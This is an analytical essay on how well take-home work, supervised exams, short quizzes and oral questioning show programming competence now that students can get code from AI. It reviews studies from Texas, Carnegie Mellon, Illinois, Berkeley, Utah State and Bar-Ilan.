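The College Board's *2025-26 Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Tools and Other Services* allows pupils on this course to use generative AI to understand coding principles, help develop code and debug it. They must understand any code they write with it and be ready to explain that code in the exam. (The College Board bans AI at every stage of AP Art and Design.) Because this course allows AI, Dawson and colleagues' objection to unenforceable bans mostly doesn't apply. But the College Board's other *AP CSP* page, which answers teachers' questions about the exam,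 also tells pupils to leave out of the extract any code they weren't actively engaged in creating. It is hard to see how a teacher would check this for code from a chatbot.

### What the written answers are evidence of

The Create task's written prompts test whether pupils understand a program they have handed in, which is a different skill from writing one unaided. The 2026 prompts required at most a line or so of new code, and the rest of the exam is multiple choice, so a pupil who reads code well could get a high score after a model had helped with most of the program. England's rules require pupils to write code under supervision, but the exam gives little evidence of how they would manage a program that takes 20 hours.

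Pupils can also prepare with a chatbot. In 2026 they had two weeks between the project deadline and the exam, enough time to have it explain the extract and write practice questions. Some would learn to read their code this way, which would not make the score less valid. Others might memorise explanations, like the pupils in New York who memorised twelve proofs, though changing the prompts each year makes that harder. Pupils can also choose a very simple procedure, which is presumably easier to explain.

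The published scores give some idea of how hard the prompts are. *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (Cortina, 2025) gives the average score for each part of one set of the 2025 questions. Each part was worth one point, so the average is also the share of pupils who earned the point.

| Part of the 2025 task | Share earning the point |
|---|---|
| Video | 94% |
| Program meets the requirements | 78% |
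| Identify an output and explain what it shows about the program | 84% |
| Say when and why a condition in the code is true | 43% |
| Describe a change that would cause a logic error, and its effect | 57% |
| Explain whether the code must change if the list grows | 57% |

Many pupils who submitted an acceptable program evidently couldn't answer a basic question about it. One pupil submitted a loop that would work for a list of any length, but answered that a longer list would require an "else" or a new function. Somebody who hadn't written the code would be likely to answer this way, but beginners also misunderstand code they wrote themselves. Some pupils also had trouble with vocabulary, and lost the point for the condition because they named the whole "if" statement instead of the true-or-false expression inside it. Pupils also answered the question about outputs under supervision, and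 it was much easier than the other three, so the gap between the program and the answers partly reflects how hard the questions were.

Overall scores stayed almost the same when the format changed. The 2022 figures (Cortina, 2022) predate ChatGPT, and those in Cortina (2024) cover the first year with supervised answers.

| Year | Pupils | Average score (1 to 5) | Share scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
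| 2022 | 134,651 | 2.91 | 63.5% |
| 2024 | 175,261 | 2.90 | 64.0% |
| 2025 | 175,935 | 2.86 | 61.7% |

These averages are weak evidence either way, because multiple-choice questions supply most of the score and 30% more pupils took the exam in 2024 than in 2022. They also don't show whether the pupils who explain their code well are the ones who can write it. To find out, someone would have to give the same pupils a supervised programming test and compare the two sets of scores. If they agreed, that would be convergent evidence.

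The AP format avoids the main objection to oral exams in England, the burden on teachers. In 2025 the College Board used 679 graders, about one for every 260 pupils, so teachers didn't have to grade their own pupils' projects for the AP score. An English exam board might be able to adopt something similar, since Ofqual's 2018 proposals allowed for pupils to work on a program beforehand and then answer exam questions about it.

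According to the College Board's *AP Course and Exam Changes*, the current course description stays in force for 2026–27, and a redesigned course follows in 2027–28. The College Board (2026) announced that pupils will then do an AI Create Project, in which they build their own AI application. The exam will still include questions about the project, according to the College Board text that theodp (2026) quotes in *College Board Delivers Another AI Ultimatum*. In AP Seminar, a research and writing course, pupils will by contrast draft and edit their essays under supervision, without access to generative AI.

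## Take-home programming assignments after ChatGPT

Many university courses still give credit for programs that students write at home. By the pass-rate calculation for the list exercise, such a program's value as evidence depends mainly on how often students who can't program hand in a good one. That rate is hard to measure, because a researcher would have to know both who can program and who used a model. Most studies examine it indirectly, through changes in grades, traces of AI in submitted code, or comparisons between homework and exams.

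### Grades in 319 Texas courses

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, examined about 507,000 enrolments in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, covering every autumn from 2018 to 2025. Texas requires public universities to post their syllabi online, so Chirikov could use the autumn 2022 syllabi to see what work each course required. The university had published them in August, three months before ChatGPT came out, so instructors can't have chosen the tasks in response to it. Chirikov used a language model to list the tasks in each syllabus, then measured a course's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that involve writing or coding. The average share was 0.24.

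Grades at American universities were already rising before ChatGPT, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Chirikov instead compared the rise in more exposed courses with the rise in less exposed ones. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the share of A grades goes from 40% to 42% in a course with no writing or coding, and from 40% to 55% in a course that consists of nothing else. The first course shows what would have happened anyway, which leaves 13 percentage points for the second course's exposure. The regression does this for all 319 courses at once:

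$$Y_{ct} = \alpha_c + \lambda_t + \beta\,(\text{Post}_t \times \text{Exposure}_c) + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $Y_{ct}$ is the share of A grades in course $c$ in year $t$. The term $\alpha_c$ accounts for courses where grading is always generous, $\lambda_t$ accounts for changes that affect every course in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is the remaining variation. $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from 2023 on and 0 before. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra rise in a course that is all writing and coding, compared with a course that has neither.

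The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.13, or 13 percentage points for a course that is all writing and coding. That is large compared with the 44% of grades that were As in 2022, but few courses are so exposed, and for a course of average exposure the estimate implies an increase of about 3 points. Most of the new As seem to have replaced A-minus and B-plus grades. The share of Ds and Fs, only about 3% to begin with, hardly changed. Before 2022, more and less exposed courses had followed similar trends, as the method requires.

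Higher grades could still mean that students had learned more, perhaps by using ChatGPT as a tutor, or that stronger students had moved into writing and coding courses. Either change should improve exam results as well as take-home work. But if a model does the take-home work, grades should rise mainly in courses where that work counts for a lot. To check, Chirikov split the courses by how much of the grade came from take-home work in 2022, dividing them at the median of 30%. The estimated effect of exposure was about 2 points in courses with less take-home work and 16 points larger in courses with more.

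| What Chirikov estimated | Change in share of A grades (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of writing and coding, all courses | 13 | 7 to 19 |
| The same, courses with little homework | 2 | −7 to 11 |
| Additional effect in courses with more homework | 16 | 4 to 29 |
| Effect of coding alone | 3 | −22 to 28 |
| Effect of oral presentations (placebo) | 6 | −12 to 24 |

The homework comparison is the study's best evidence that students were handing in work they hadn't done, but it isn't conclusive. The range for courses with little homework is consistent with some real learning, and the study compares different courses rather than the same students' homework and exams. A course that grades mostly essays may teach different skills from one that grades mostly exams, and a chatbot might help students learn the essay course's skills more. Chirikov cites a similar result from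 an Israeli university, where Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd found in 2025 that grades rose in courses assessed at home.

The placebo test uses courses with many oral presentations, which should show no effect because AI is less useful for a presentation than for an essay. The estimate for these courses is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its range also includes 13 points, so the test can't rule out an effect that large.

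The study is hard to apply to programming, mainly because it pools writing with coding and nearly all of the exposure is writing. Only 6.6% of the courses (about 21) had any coding task in the syllabus. The estimate for coding alone is close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a large rise or a large fall. Chirikov's result makes it likely that unsupervised writing has lost value as evidence, and the same is probably true of code, which models also write well. Establishing that requires evidence from programming courses.

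### An assignment that stayed the same

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines a programming assignment that hardly changed for five years, in a Carnegie Mellon University cloud computing course taken almost entirely by graduate students. Students analyse a network of Twitter users and implement PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the members of a network by who links to them, to find the most influential users. The course supplies 60 lines of code, and a solution needs as few as 40 more. Students can submit as often as they like before the deadline, and an automatic grader scores each submission. The course forbids AI on individual projects.

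The data cover 721 enrolments over five semesters before ChatGPT and five after. In nine of the ten semesters, nearly everyone ended with full marks. An instructor looking only at the scores would have had no reason to think anything had changed.

After ChatGPT, students' final solutions became longer, and the median number of submissions rose from two to three. Students typically changed about three times as many lines between one submission and the next. A model asked to fix one part of a program often rewrites other parts too, so we would expect large edits if students were pasting in a model's code. Each new submission also improved the score by less than before.

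None of this shows which students used a model, and students also make large edits without AI. Students who made larger edits did slightly worse on the course's individual projects (a correlation of −0.16), but this was also true before ChatGPT. Because the assignment never changed, some students may also have obtained solutions from earlier years. Zhang and colleagues suspect that students are learning less because they rely too much on models, but they can't confirm this because they didn't compare the code with supervised work. Average scores on the individual projects fell slightly after 2022, while team project scores rose, possibly because teams now use a chatbot as an uncredited member.

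The score may not have been very informative before ChatGPT either, since almost everyone already got full marks. But an instructor could at least argue then that everyone had passed because they had done the work.

### Homework and exams compared

The Illinois course that set the list exercise does have supervised exams. Chen and colleagues studied 550 of its students from autumn 2022, the semester in which ChatGPT appeared, and 433 from spring 2023, all under the same instructor. In the second semester, some students were finishing homework very quickly. One submission, a seven-line program, took 17 seconds, including the time to read the question.

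The researchers read through unusual solutions and settled on four markers of copied code:

- syntax that the course hadn't taught, such as `[num - x for num in numbers]` in place of a loop
- comments, which the course neither emphasised nor required
- `print` statements in questions that didn't call for any output
- code outside the function, usually a test call

Any of these markers can appear in honest work, so the error rates matter. Homework contained the markers about ten times as often as exams did. If students write in the same style in both settings, about 10% of the marked homework answers were their own work. The true share may be higher, since students hurrying through an exam probably write fewer comments. To see how much copying the markers missed, Chen and colleagues collected solutions to 23 questions from ChatGPT and from websites students already used, such as Chegg. About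 85% of these solutions contained markers, but the researchers had picked questions on which markers were common, so in practice the markers probably missed more than 15% of copied answers.

Marked answers became only slightly more common in spring 2023. The mix of marks changed more, with comments becoming more frequent and stray test code and `print` statements less frequent. ChatGPT's answers differ from those on the older websites in the same way, so much of the early use of ChatGPT seems to have replaced existing copying.

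The course also offered a more direct measure, because a week before each supervised exam, students took a quiz with almost the same structure on their own computers, at a time of their choosing. They typically scored around 10 percentage points higher on the quiz than on the exam, and the gap was larger in the semester after ChatGPT became popular. Exam nerves could account for some of the gap, although the extra week to study and the practice run should have helped students on the exam.

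Students with markers of copying in more of their homework answers did worse on the final exam than their first exam predicted. A student with markers in a quarter of the answers would score about 12 points lower in the autumn and 9 points lower in the spring, and the difference between semesters could easily be chance. The researchers call the lower scores learning loss, but a student who falls behind for some other reason halfway through a course might both copy more and do worse on the final. The estimated loss per copied answer is probably also too high, because the markers miss some copying.

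Students with more of the markers in their homework had lower final exam scores, with correlations of −0.43 and −0.32 in the two semesters. For markers in the supervised exams themselves, the correlations were slightly positive, at 0.11 and 0.09. This is a kind of discriminant evidence for the markers as a measure, since they seem to have picked up copying rather than a style that weak programmers favour.

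These results are dated because they concern ChatGPT's first months and GPT-3.5, a model that current ones have long surpassed. Chen and colleagues expected students to learn to ask for code without the telltale markers, and warned against using them to accuse anyone.

More recent data suggest that the problem has grown. *Argus* (2026) describes a system that scores homework for signs of AI use, and compares each student's average score with their exam results. The correlation was 0.16 in spring 2020 and close to zero in 2022 and 2023. In spring 2026 it was about −0.52 on the two midterms and −0.31 on the final exam, so students whose homework looked more like a model's tended to do worse in exams. AI use may have held these students back, or weaker students may have used more AI. Either way, good homework overstates what those students can do.

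*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses an extreme case from outside programming, a class of 59 students. On the take-home midterm, 54 of them scored above 90 and 23 scored exactly 100. Scores on the final ranged from zero to 95, and their correlation with midterm scores was 0.06, so the midterm barely predicted who would do well. The clustering of midterm scores above 90 would weaken any correlation, but even among the 36 students who scored below 100 it was only 0.09. The class had attracted wide public attention for its scores, so it is unlikely to be typical.

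### Failing grades at Berkeley

In June 2026 Litong Deng reported in The Daily Californian, a student newspaper, that failing grades had jumped in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the article, 35.3% of students in CS 10 and 10.6% in CS 61A, both introductory courses, got an F that spring. In the previous two springs, neither course had given Fs to more than 10% of its students. The department's guidelines suggest 7% for Ds and Fs combined.

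At least for CS 10, the course's rules don't fit the explanation that students who had relied on AI were failing once they had to work alone. According to CS10's *Syllabus*, the exams were themselves take-home. Students could use their notes and work for as long as they liked within a 48-hour window. They could retake questions they had got wrong, and the course kept their best score on each. Exams counted for 37.5% of the grade, and most of the rest came from projects and labs. A student who ignored the course's ban on AI-generated answers could presumably have passed easily, so outsourcing work to AI should have lowered the failure rate, as it apparently raised grades in Texas.

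The Berkeley figures are a reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence about AI. Instructors mentioned reliance on AI, but also students' weak preparation in mathematics and a shortage of teaching staff. Some of the Fs may have been penalties for misconduct, or have gone to students who stopped handing in work, and the totals don't separate these. CS 10 also gave an F to anyone with fewer than 240 of the 400 points and didn't grade on a curve, so a weaker intake would directly produce more Fs. UCLA Faculty Association's *sliding into problem* (2026), which quotes the article, notes that the same professor, Dan Garcia, taught both courses that spring, so the two increases may not be independent.

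### Experiments on learning with AI

The studies of homework and exams can't show whether AI holds students back or whether struggling students turn to AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) avoided this problem in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by randomly choosing who could use AI. Their 52 participants programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone got a short introduction and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half the participants had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution to either task.

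Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to *AI assistance coding skills*, a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that the researchers worked with. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, perhaps because participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

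All 26 people with the assistant completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. But the group without the assistant scored higher on the quiz, so judging the two groups by their finished programs would have reversed their quiz ranking.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four simply had it write the code and averaged 39%. Two had it write the code, then asked questions about it, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. A grader who saw only the submitted code would have trouble telling the first two groups apart. But the groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the averages may reflect differences between the participants more than the effects of how they used the assistant.

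Engineer's Codex's *AI Analysis* dismisses the two-person average as statistically meaningless, which seems right, and raises two broader objections. The first is that the quiz favoured the group without AI because it included no code-writing, the skill with which AI helps most. That would be a fair complaint if the aim were to measure what people can do with AI. For a teacher who wants to know what students can do unaided, the problem is that the experiment never tested whether participants could write Trio code on their own. The group without AI had just practised doing so and would probably have done better. The second objection is that half an hour with a tutorial isn't meaningful skill formation. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could, whereas a student with a week for an assignment might ask more questions.

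For take-home work, the failed pilot studies may be as informative as the main result. In the first, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. These were paid crowdworkers with no grade at stake, so the figures don't carry over directly to students, who have more to gain from cheating and more to lose if caught. The researchers got a group that worked without AI only after they switched to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

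Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, including one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants and supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised participants' scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was mainly among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's work while they had access to it but lowered their performance afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

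Using AI doesn't always mean that a student lacks the skill. In a computer science course that allowed AI, *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) found no meaningful linear relationship between how much AI students said they had used on an assignment and how well they did on an in-person quiz about it. Self-reports are unreliable, but these students had less reason than most to hide their AI use. The share of students who hand in good code they couldn't write themselves probably differs a lot between such a course and one where a third of the class quietly ignores a ban.

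## Supervised exams and short tests after open assignments

When students write code under supervision, the instructor no longer has to guess how many of them used a model. If students who lack the skill mostly fail without a model, a pass is again good evidence of competence. But supervision only ensures that the student wrote the code. The instructor still needs other evidence that someone who can write a short function in ten minutes could manage a program that takes a month.

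The simplest supervised exam uses paper. *The Impact of Guided GenAI Use and Paper-Based Testing on Student Engagement* (Zobaed, Stone and Paranjpe, 2026) describes a Python course with 19 students at a historically Black university. The course moved its quizzes to paper in autumn 2025, after students had learned to get round the online monitoring software. The average score fell from 91.7 on the last online quiz to 73.6 on the first paper one. The researchers think AI had inflated the earlier scores, which is plausible, but the students had also lost the chance to run their code and correct it. Graders partly made up for this by ignoring typos and missing colons. Over the next four quizzes the average rose to 89.7. Students may have learned more once they had to, or may just have got used to writing code by hand.

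### The Illinois testing centre

In a testing centre, students can use a computer but not a model. Fox, in *Computer-Based Testing at UC Berkeley*, supports a return to human proctors but considers computer-based exams far superior to handwritten ones. Berkeley took its inspiration from a centre that the University of Illinois opened in 2014. Zilles, West and colleagues describe that centre in detail in *Every University Should Have a Computer-Based Testing Facility*.

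At the University of Illinois Computer-Based Testing Facility, software builds each student's exam by picking each question from a pool of similar ones. Many of the questions are generators, short programs that fill in different numbers or conditions for each student. One student might have to count the values above 10 in a list, and another the values below 7. Because the exams differ, students can take them at different times. They book a time within a window of two to four days, so a room with 85 seats can serve a course of more than 500 students. According to the facility's *For Prospective Faculty*, the machines offer only a web browser, a firewall blocks everything except the test, and trained proctors watch every session. Students can still compile, test and debug their programs before submitting them, and the software grades most answers immediately.

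When students take an exam at different times, those who go early can pass on the questions. Chen, West and Zilles (2018) studied this in a course with 425 students in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?*. According to a summary of the research by Zilles and colleagues, students gained no significant advantage when the course varied the numbers and also drew each problem from a pool of two to four. Silva, West and Zilles (2020) found that students who took non-programming exams at different times scored on average only 3% higher than students who took them together, and that random questions reduced the difference.

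But drawing questions at random from a pool can make an exam less fair. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, checked the pools for four exams in an Illinois Python course. More than 60% of the pairs of questions from the same pool had average scores within about 10% of each other. Scores for the other pairs differed by more, so some students got harder questions by chance. These differences matter less on an exam with many questions.

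*Reflections on 10 years of Operating a Computer-based Testing Facility* (Sosnowski, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 0.05% of bookings led to an actionable cheating case, a figure that includes only cheating that proctors noticed. For a while, some students copied notes from their phones onto scratch paper while proctors were checking people in, then claimed to have written the notes from memory. The facility now forbids writing before the exam starts. It also doesn't readmit anyone who leaves a 50-minute exam to use the toilet, which could lower a few students' scores for a reason unrelated to programming.

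An exam costs about $2, including proctoring, scheduling and grading. Zilles and colleagues give a similar estimate, but it leaves out the cost of the room. Instructors also have to write the question generators, which is the biggest obstacle for new courses. Larger rooms cost less per student because every room has two proctors, whose wages come to $1.21 per student for an hour of testing in a room with 33 seats and 40 cents in one with 100. Smaller departments can still run a testing centre. *One Solution to Addressing Assessment Logistical Problems* (Downey, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes one at the University of California, Riverside, that was set up with 29 computers from old labs and ran more than 6,000 exams in two academic quarters.

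Exams that are cheaper to run can also be held more often. An Illinois engineering course replaced two long paper exams with five 50-minute exams in the centre, and students could retake each one a week later. Compared with the year before, the number of Ds and Fs on the same final exam fell by more than half, and the number of As doubled. The comparison covers only two classes, and the benefit probably came more from the frequent testing than from the supervision. Frequent exams also include more tasks, which makes the scores more dependable, as the science tests of the 1990s showed.

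### Five kinds of question about one program

Programming exams contain several kinds of question, and they don't all measure the same skill. This (invented) function can illustrate them:

```python
def mystery(values):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(values)):
        if values[i] > values[i - 1]:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

In a tracing question, the student gives the code's output. For `mystery([12, 15, 15, 11, 14])` the answer is 2, because only the first 15 and the 14 are higher than the value before them. To get this right, the student has to follow the loop step by step and notice that the second 15 doesn't count.

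On a computer that runs code, a student can paste the function in and read off the answer. Fowler and colleagues therefore relied mainly on reverse tracing, where the student gets the output and must find a missing input. For example, the student might have to find the whole number `x` that makes `mystery([61, x, 63])` return 2, which is 62. Running the code doesn't help much unless the student understands it, and earlier research had found that students do about equally well on such questions whether or not they can run code.

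In a Parsons problem, the student gets the lines of a program in random order and has to put them in order. This requires some grasp of how the parts fit together, but rules of thumb also help, since `def` has to come first and `return` usually comes last. Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, set one in a Java exam and were surprised that students averaged 83%.

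In another kind of question, the student explains the code's purpose in plain English. A good answer here is "it counts how often a value is higher than the one before". A student who writes that the function sets `count` to 0, goes through the list and sometimes adds 1 would get fewer marks, because a student can translate each line without seeing what the lines do together.

For a debugging question, the examiner could change the third line to `for i in range(len(values)):`. The function still returns 2 for the list above, but it returns 1 for `[15, 12]`, where the right answer is 0. The loop now starts at position 0 and compares the first value with `values[-1]`, which in Python is the last value. The result is wrong only when the first value is higher than the last, so a student who tries one or two lists could miss the fault.

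Finally, a writing question might ask for a function that takes a list of daily temperatures and returns the number of days that were warmer than the day before. The student has to work out that this means comparing neighbouring values, and that the loop should start at the second value. In the other four questions, the code already contains these decisions.

### Whether tracing and explaining can replace writing

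Before exams moved to computers, tracing questions were attractive because they were much quicker to grade than handwritten programs. If students who trace code well also write programs well, an exam could perhaps leave out the writing questions.

Lopez and colleagues analysed the exams of 38 students at the end of a first Java course. Venables, Tan and Lister, in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, did much the same with 32 students elsewhere. Both studies found strong correlations:

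| Relationship with writing scores | Lopez and colleagues | Venables and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing code with loops (correlation) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Explaining code (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Tracing and explaining combined (share of variance) | 46% | 66% |

No question perfectly predicts how well students write code, not even another code-writing question. In Venables and colleagues' exam, two similar loop tasks shared 80% of their variance. For those two tasks and a third that required nested "if" statements, the figure was 54%. So the 66% for tracing and explaining is impressive, though probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the weights that best fit the same 32 students.

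A high correlation doesn't mean that a good tracer can write, however. Lister, Fidge and Teague, in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, studied 146 Python students who had already done well on some easier questions. This table shows how many of them gave a good answer to a writing question:

| Tracing questions right (of 3) | Students | Share who wrote a good answer |
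|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 | 65% |
| 2 | 38 | 53% |
| 1 | 18 | 11% |
| 0 | 4 | 0% |

Overall, 53% of the students wrote a good answer. Among those with a perfect tracing score, only 65% did, so an exam that certified all of them would wrongly certify about a third of them. Among students who scored 0 or 1 on tracing, 9% wrote a good answer. Tracing questions are therefore much more useful for finding students who can't write code yet than for certifying those who can. Explanation questions were slightly better for certifying students, since 70% of those who explained all four programs correctly also wrote a good answer.

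Tracing and explaining code are more informative together. Of the 12 students in Venables and colleagues' class who traced more than half of the programs correctly and explained both programs they were given, 10 did well on the loop-writing tasks. Of another 12 who traced equally well but missed at least one explanation, only 2 did well. These numbers are small, and Venables and colleagues warn that the results depend a lot on the particular questions.

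Lister and his collaborators suspected that students need some skill at tracing code before they can explain it, and some skill at both before they can write it systematically. Fowler and colleagues tested a version of this hypothesis with more than 600 students. They compared 151 possible arrangements of the skills, and the original one ranked between 9th and 125th, depending on the exam. The skills were so strongly correlated that the scores couldn't show which skill depends on which. This makes it harder to decide what to teach first, but it matters less for assessment, where a strong correlation is useful whatever its cause.

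These studies all predate ChatGPT, when beginners had to write a lot of code to get through a course. Students who learn with a model may mostly read code and write little, which could make them good at tracing and explaining code but not at writing it. If so, the correlations would be lower today, and an instructor who relied on the old ones would overestimate how well students can write code. To rule this out, researchers would have to give current students both kinds of question.

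The case for avoiding code-writing questions is also weaker than it used to be, because software in a testing centre can grade a function by running it. Plain-English explanations now take more work to grade. Fowler and colleagues had two people grade each one and a third settle disagreements. It seems sensible to keep at least a few code-writing questions, and to use the other kinds mainly to work out why a student failed them.

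### A written quiz just after the deadline

Some instructors let students use AI at home and then test them under supervision to check whether they understood the result. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* calls this approach "open and verify". Chan-Jin Chung tried it in autumn 2025 at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan, in a course on evolutionary computation and deep learning with 13 graduate students and one undergraduate.

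For each assignment, students had to state what percentage of the code came from AI and confirm that they understood every part and could modify it. Immediately after the deadline, they took a closed-book paper quiz in class. They might have to describe their algorithm in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), fill in missing lines, explain a passage of code or predict its output. Most assignments had previously counted for 5% of the grade. Chung cut the first five to 2% each and made the quiz on each one worth 5%. A student who handed in a model's code without reading it would therefore earn less than a third of the combined marks for the assignment and quiz.

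The correlations between students' reported AI use and their scores on the four quizzes ranged from −0.16 to 0.13. Chung concludes that the quizzes reduced the risk of students handing their thinking over to AI. But with 14 students, the approximate 95% range for the first quiz runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. There was also no comparison class, so even a true correlation of zero wouldn't show that the quizzes helped, because the students might have learned just as much without them.

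In a survey, 93% of students agreed that the quizzes had motivated them to read and understand the code, and 86% agreed that the quizzes accurately tested their understanding. Chung was both their instructor and the researcher, which may have made their answers more positive, although the survey did not affect grades. One student wrote that AI tools help with learning concepts but make it harder to complete coursework without them.

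The study is more useful as a description of a workable design than as evidence of its effects. Quizzes like these mostly test whether students understand code, and Chung intends the method for advanced courses, where students have already passed introductory programming. Using it there is reasonable only if passing the introductory courses still shows that students can write code themselves.

In 2015, an Illinois course on programming languages used a stricter check. For four of its 11 assignments, students no longer submitted their programs but instead rewrote a randomly chosen fifth of the assignment in the testing centre. This tests directly whether students can write the code, and because the fifth is chosen at random, a student relying on someone else's solution would have to memorise all of it. Fewer students failed the final exam than in the previous year, but the course had also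 moved its mid-term exams from paper to computers, so it isn't clear how much the rewriting contributed.

### What doesn't fit into an exam

More than 90% of the exams at the Illinois centre last 50 minutes, which is too short for a large part of programming. *Generative AI in Programming Education*, by Craig, Denny and colleagues, includes a survey of people who teach introductory programming at Danish universities and colleges. They typically described programming as turning a design into code, but when asked what makes a good programmer, they also mentioned analysing the problem, specifying what the program should do, and evaluating whether the result solves it. A short exam mostly tests whether students can turn a design into code.

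A supervised exam also tests only the easier part of debugging and maintenance. To find a fault in a six-line function, a student has only six lines to search. In a large program, finding the right file may take most of the time, and the repair may break something that another programmer wrote years ago. An exam that claims to measure programming competence in general therefore suffers from construct underrepresentation, however well it is supervised. Longer exams would help a little, but they still couldn't test how a student deals with a design decision that turns out to be a mistake three weeks later.

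Zilles and colleagues accept this and recommend using the centre for skills that software can grade and having people grade open-ended work. They report that several large Illinois courses brought back projects because teaching assistants no longer had to run and grade exams. But they wrote this before ChatGPT, and a project done at home now has the same authorship problem as other take-home work.

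How a course combines open assignments with supervised tests matters a great deal. In Chung's course, the assignments and term project were worth 45% of the grade, and the quizzes and final exam 55%. A student who got full marks for the first part with a model's help, and only 30% for the second, would get about 62% overall, a pass in many places. A course can prevent this by requiring a pass in the supervised part before the project counts. The exam is then evidence that the student can write short programs alone, and the project is evidence that they can deliver a larger one with whatever help was available. Neither is direct evidence that the student could have designed the larger program alone, but an examiner can get some by questioning the student about it in person.

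## Questioning students on their own code

Even before students could get code from a model, some of them couldn't explain programs they had just written. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, studied an online JavaScript course in Finland, aimed mainly at working adults. After three of the exercises, the course asked students two or three questions about the program they had submitted. In one exercise they had to write a function that joins a note and a pitch, so that `"G"` and `4` produce `"G4"`. A solution can be very short:

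```javascript
function getPitchedNote(note, pitch) {
    return note + pitch;
}
```

Students then had to name the function's parameters (here `note` and `pitch`), say where the values came from when they tried the function on a web page supplied with the exercise, and explain the difference between returning a value and printing it. Of the 72 students whose function passed every test, 27 got at least one answer wrong. After an exercise on loops, 20 of 66 did.

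This doesn't mean that a third of these students failed to understand their programs. Only one student whose function passed got the parameter names wrong. The question about the web page was partly about code the students hadn't written, and the one about printing tested a general concept. Many students weren't native speakers of English, the language of the course. Any answer earned the same few points, so students had little reason to be careful. Lehtinen and colleagues say they don't yet know whether such questions measure understanding, vocabulary or careful answering.

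Still, the answers gave information that the test results didn't. Among students whose function passed the tests, those who answered every question correctly earned a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those who made a mistake. After the loops exercise, the gap was smaller (86% compared with 71%) and could have been due to chance.

### Interviews with teaching assistants

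An examiner can follow up on a vague answer, which a written form can't do. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about assessment in computing, describes live questioning as reliable however the student produced the code, because the student has to be there and answer. The participants' most consistent objection was that it doesn't scale. Ohmann and Novak (2025), in *A Multi-Institutional Assessment of Oral Exams in Software Courses*, found oral exams practical in classes of about 20. Larger courses need more examiners. In an introductory course with 628 students, 21 members of staff gave every student two five-minute oral exams, which took about 180 staff hours. Ellis and colleagues described that course in 2026, and these figures come from the summary in *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026).

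Some courses make time for interviews by cutting teaching time. At the University of Washington, Kannam, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned most of the weekly sections led by teaching assistants into interviews about take-home programs. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python course with 96 students at Utah State University that cancelled one class in three. Students could use AI as they liked, but within 48 hours of each deadline they had to spend 15 minutes explaining their program, usually to one of 11 trained teaching assistants. Interviewing the whole class would take 24 hours per assignment. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's grade and the program for 30%, and a student who missed the interview got zero for both.

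Average scores on the two supervised exams were about the same as in the two previous years, when the course had banned AI. The share of characters that students pasted rather than typed into their programs rose from 61% to 68%. Fowles and colleagues take this as a sign that students used AI more without learning less. However, the exams consisted of multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, so they can't show whether students still learned to write code. The 61% isn't a clean baseline either, because it includes students moving their own code around and probably some AI use despite the ban. The course replaced its lectures with videos and class activities at the same time, so we can't isolate the effect of the interviews.

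### An automated examiner at Bar-Ilan University

Sarne and colleagues had a language model question students about their code. They ran their system in spring 2026 in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, with 247 students and three programming exercises. Students could use AI to write their programs. One lecture group was due to take an exam on the first exercise, the other on the second, and both on the third. There were 546 sittings, including retakes and abandoned attempts.

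The student sits at a locked-down computer in a room with cameras but no invigilator. The screen shows the student's own code on one side and a dialogue on the other. An examiner running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asks three questions in 16 minutes. Sarne and colleagues call the exam oral because students defend their work in dialogue, although the students type their answers.

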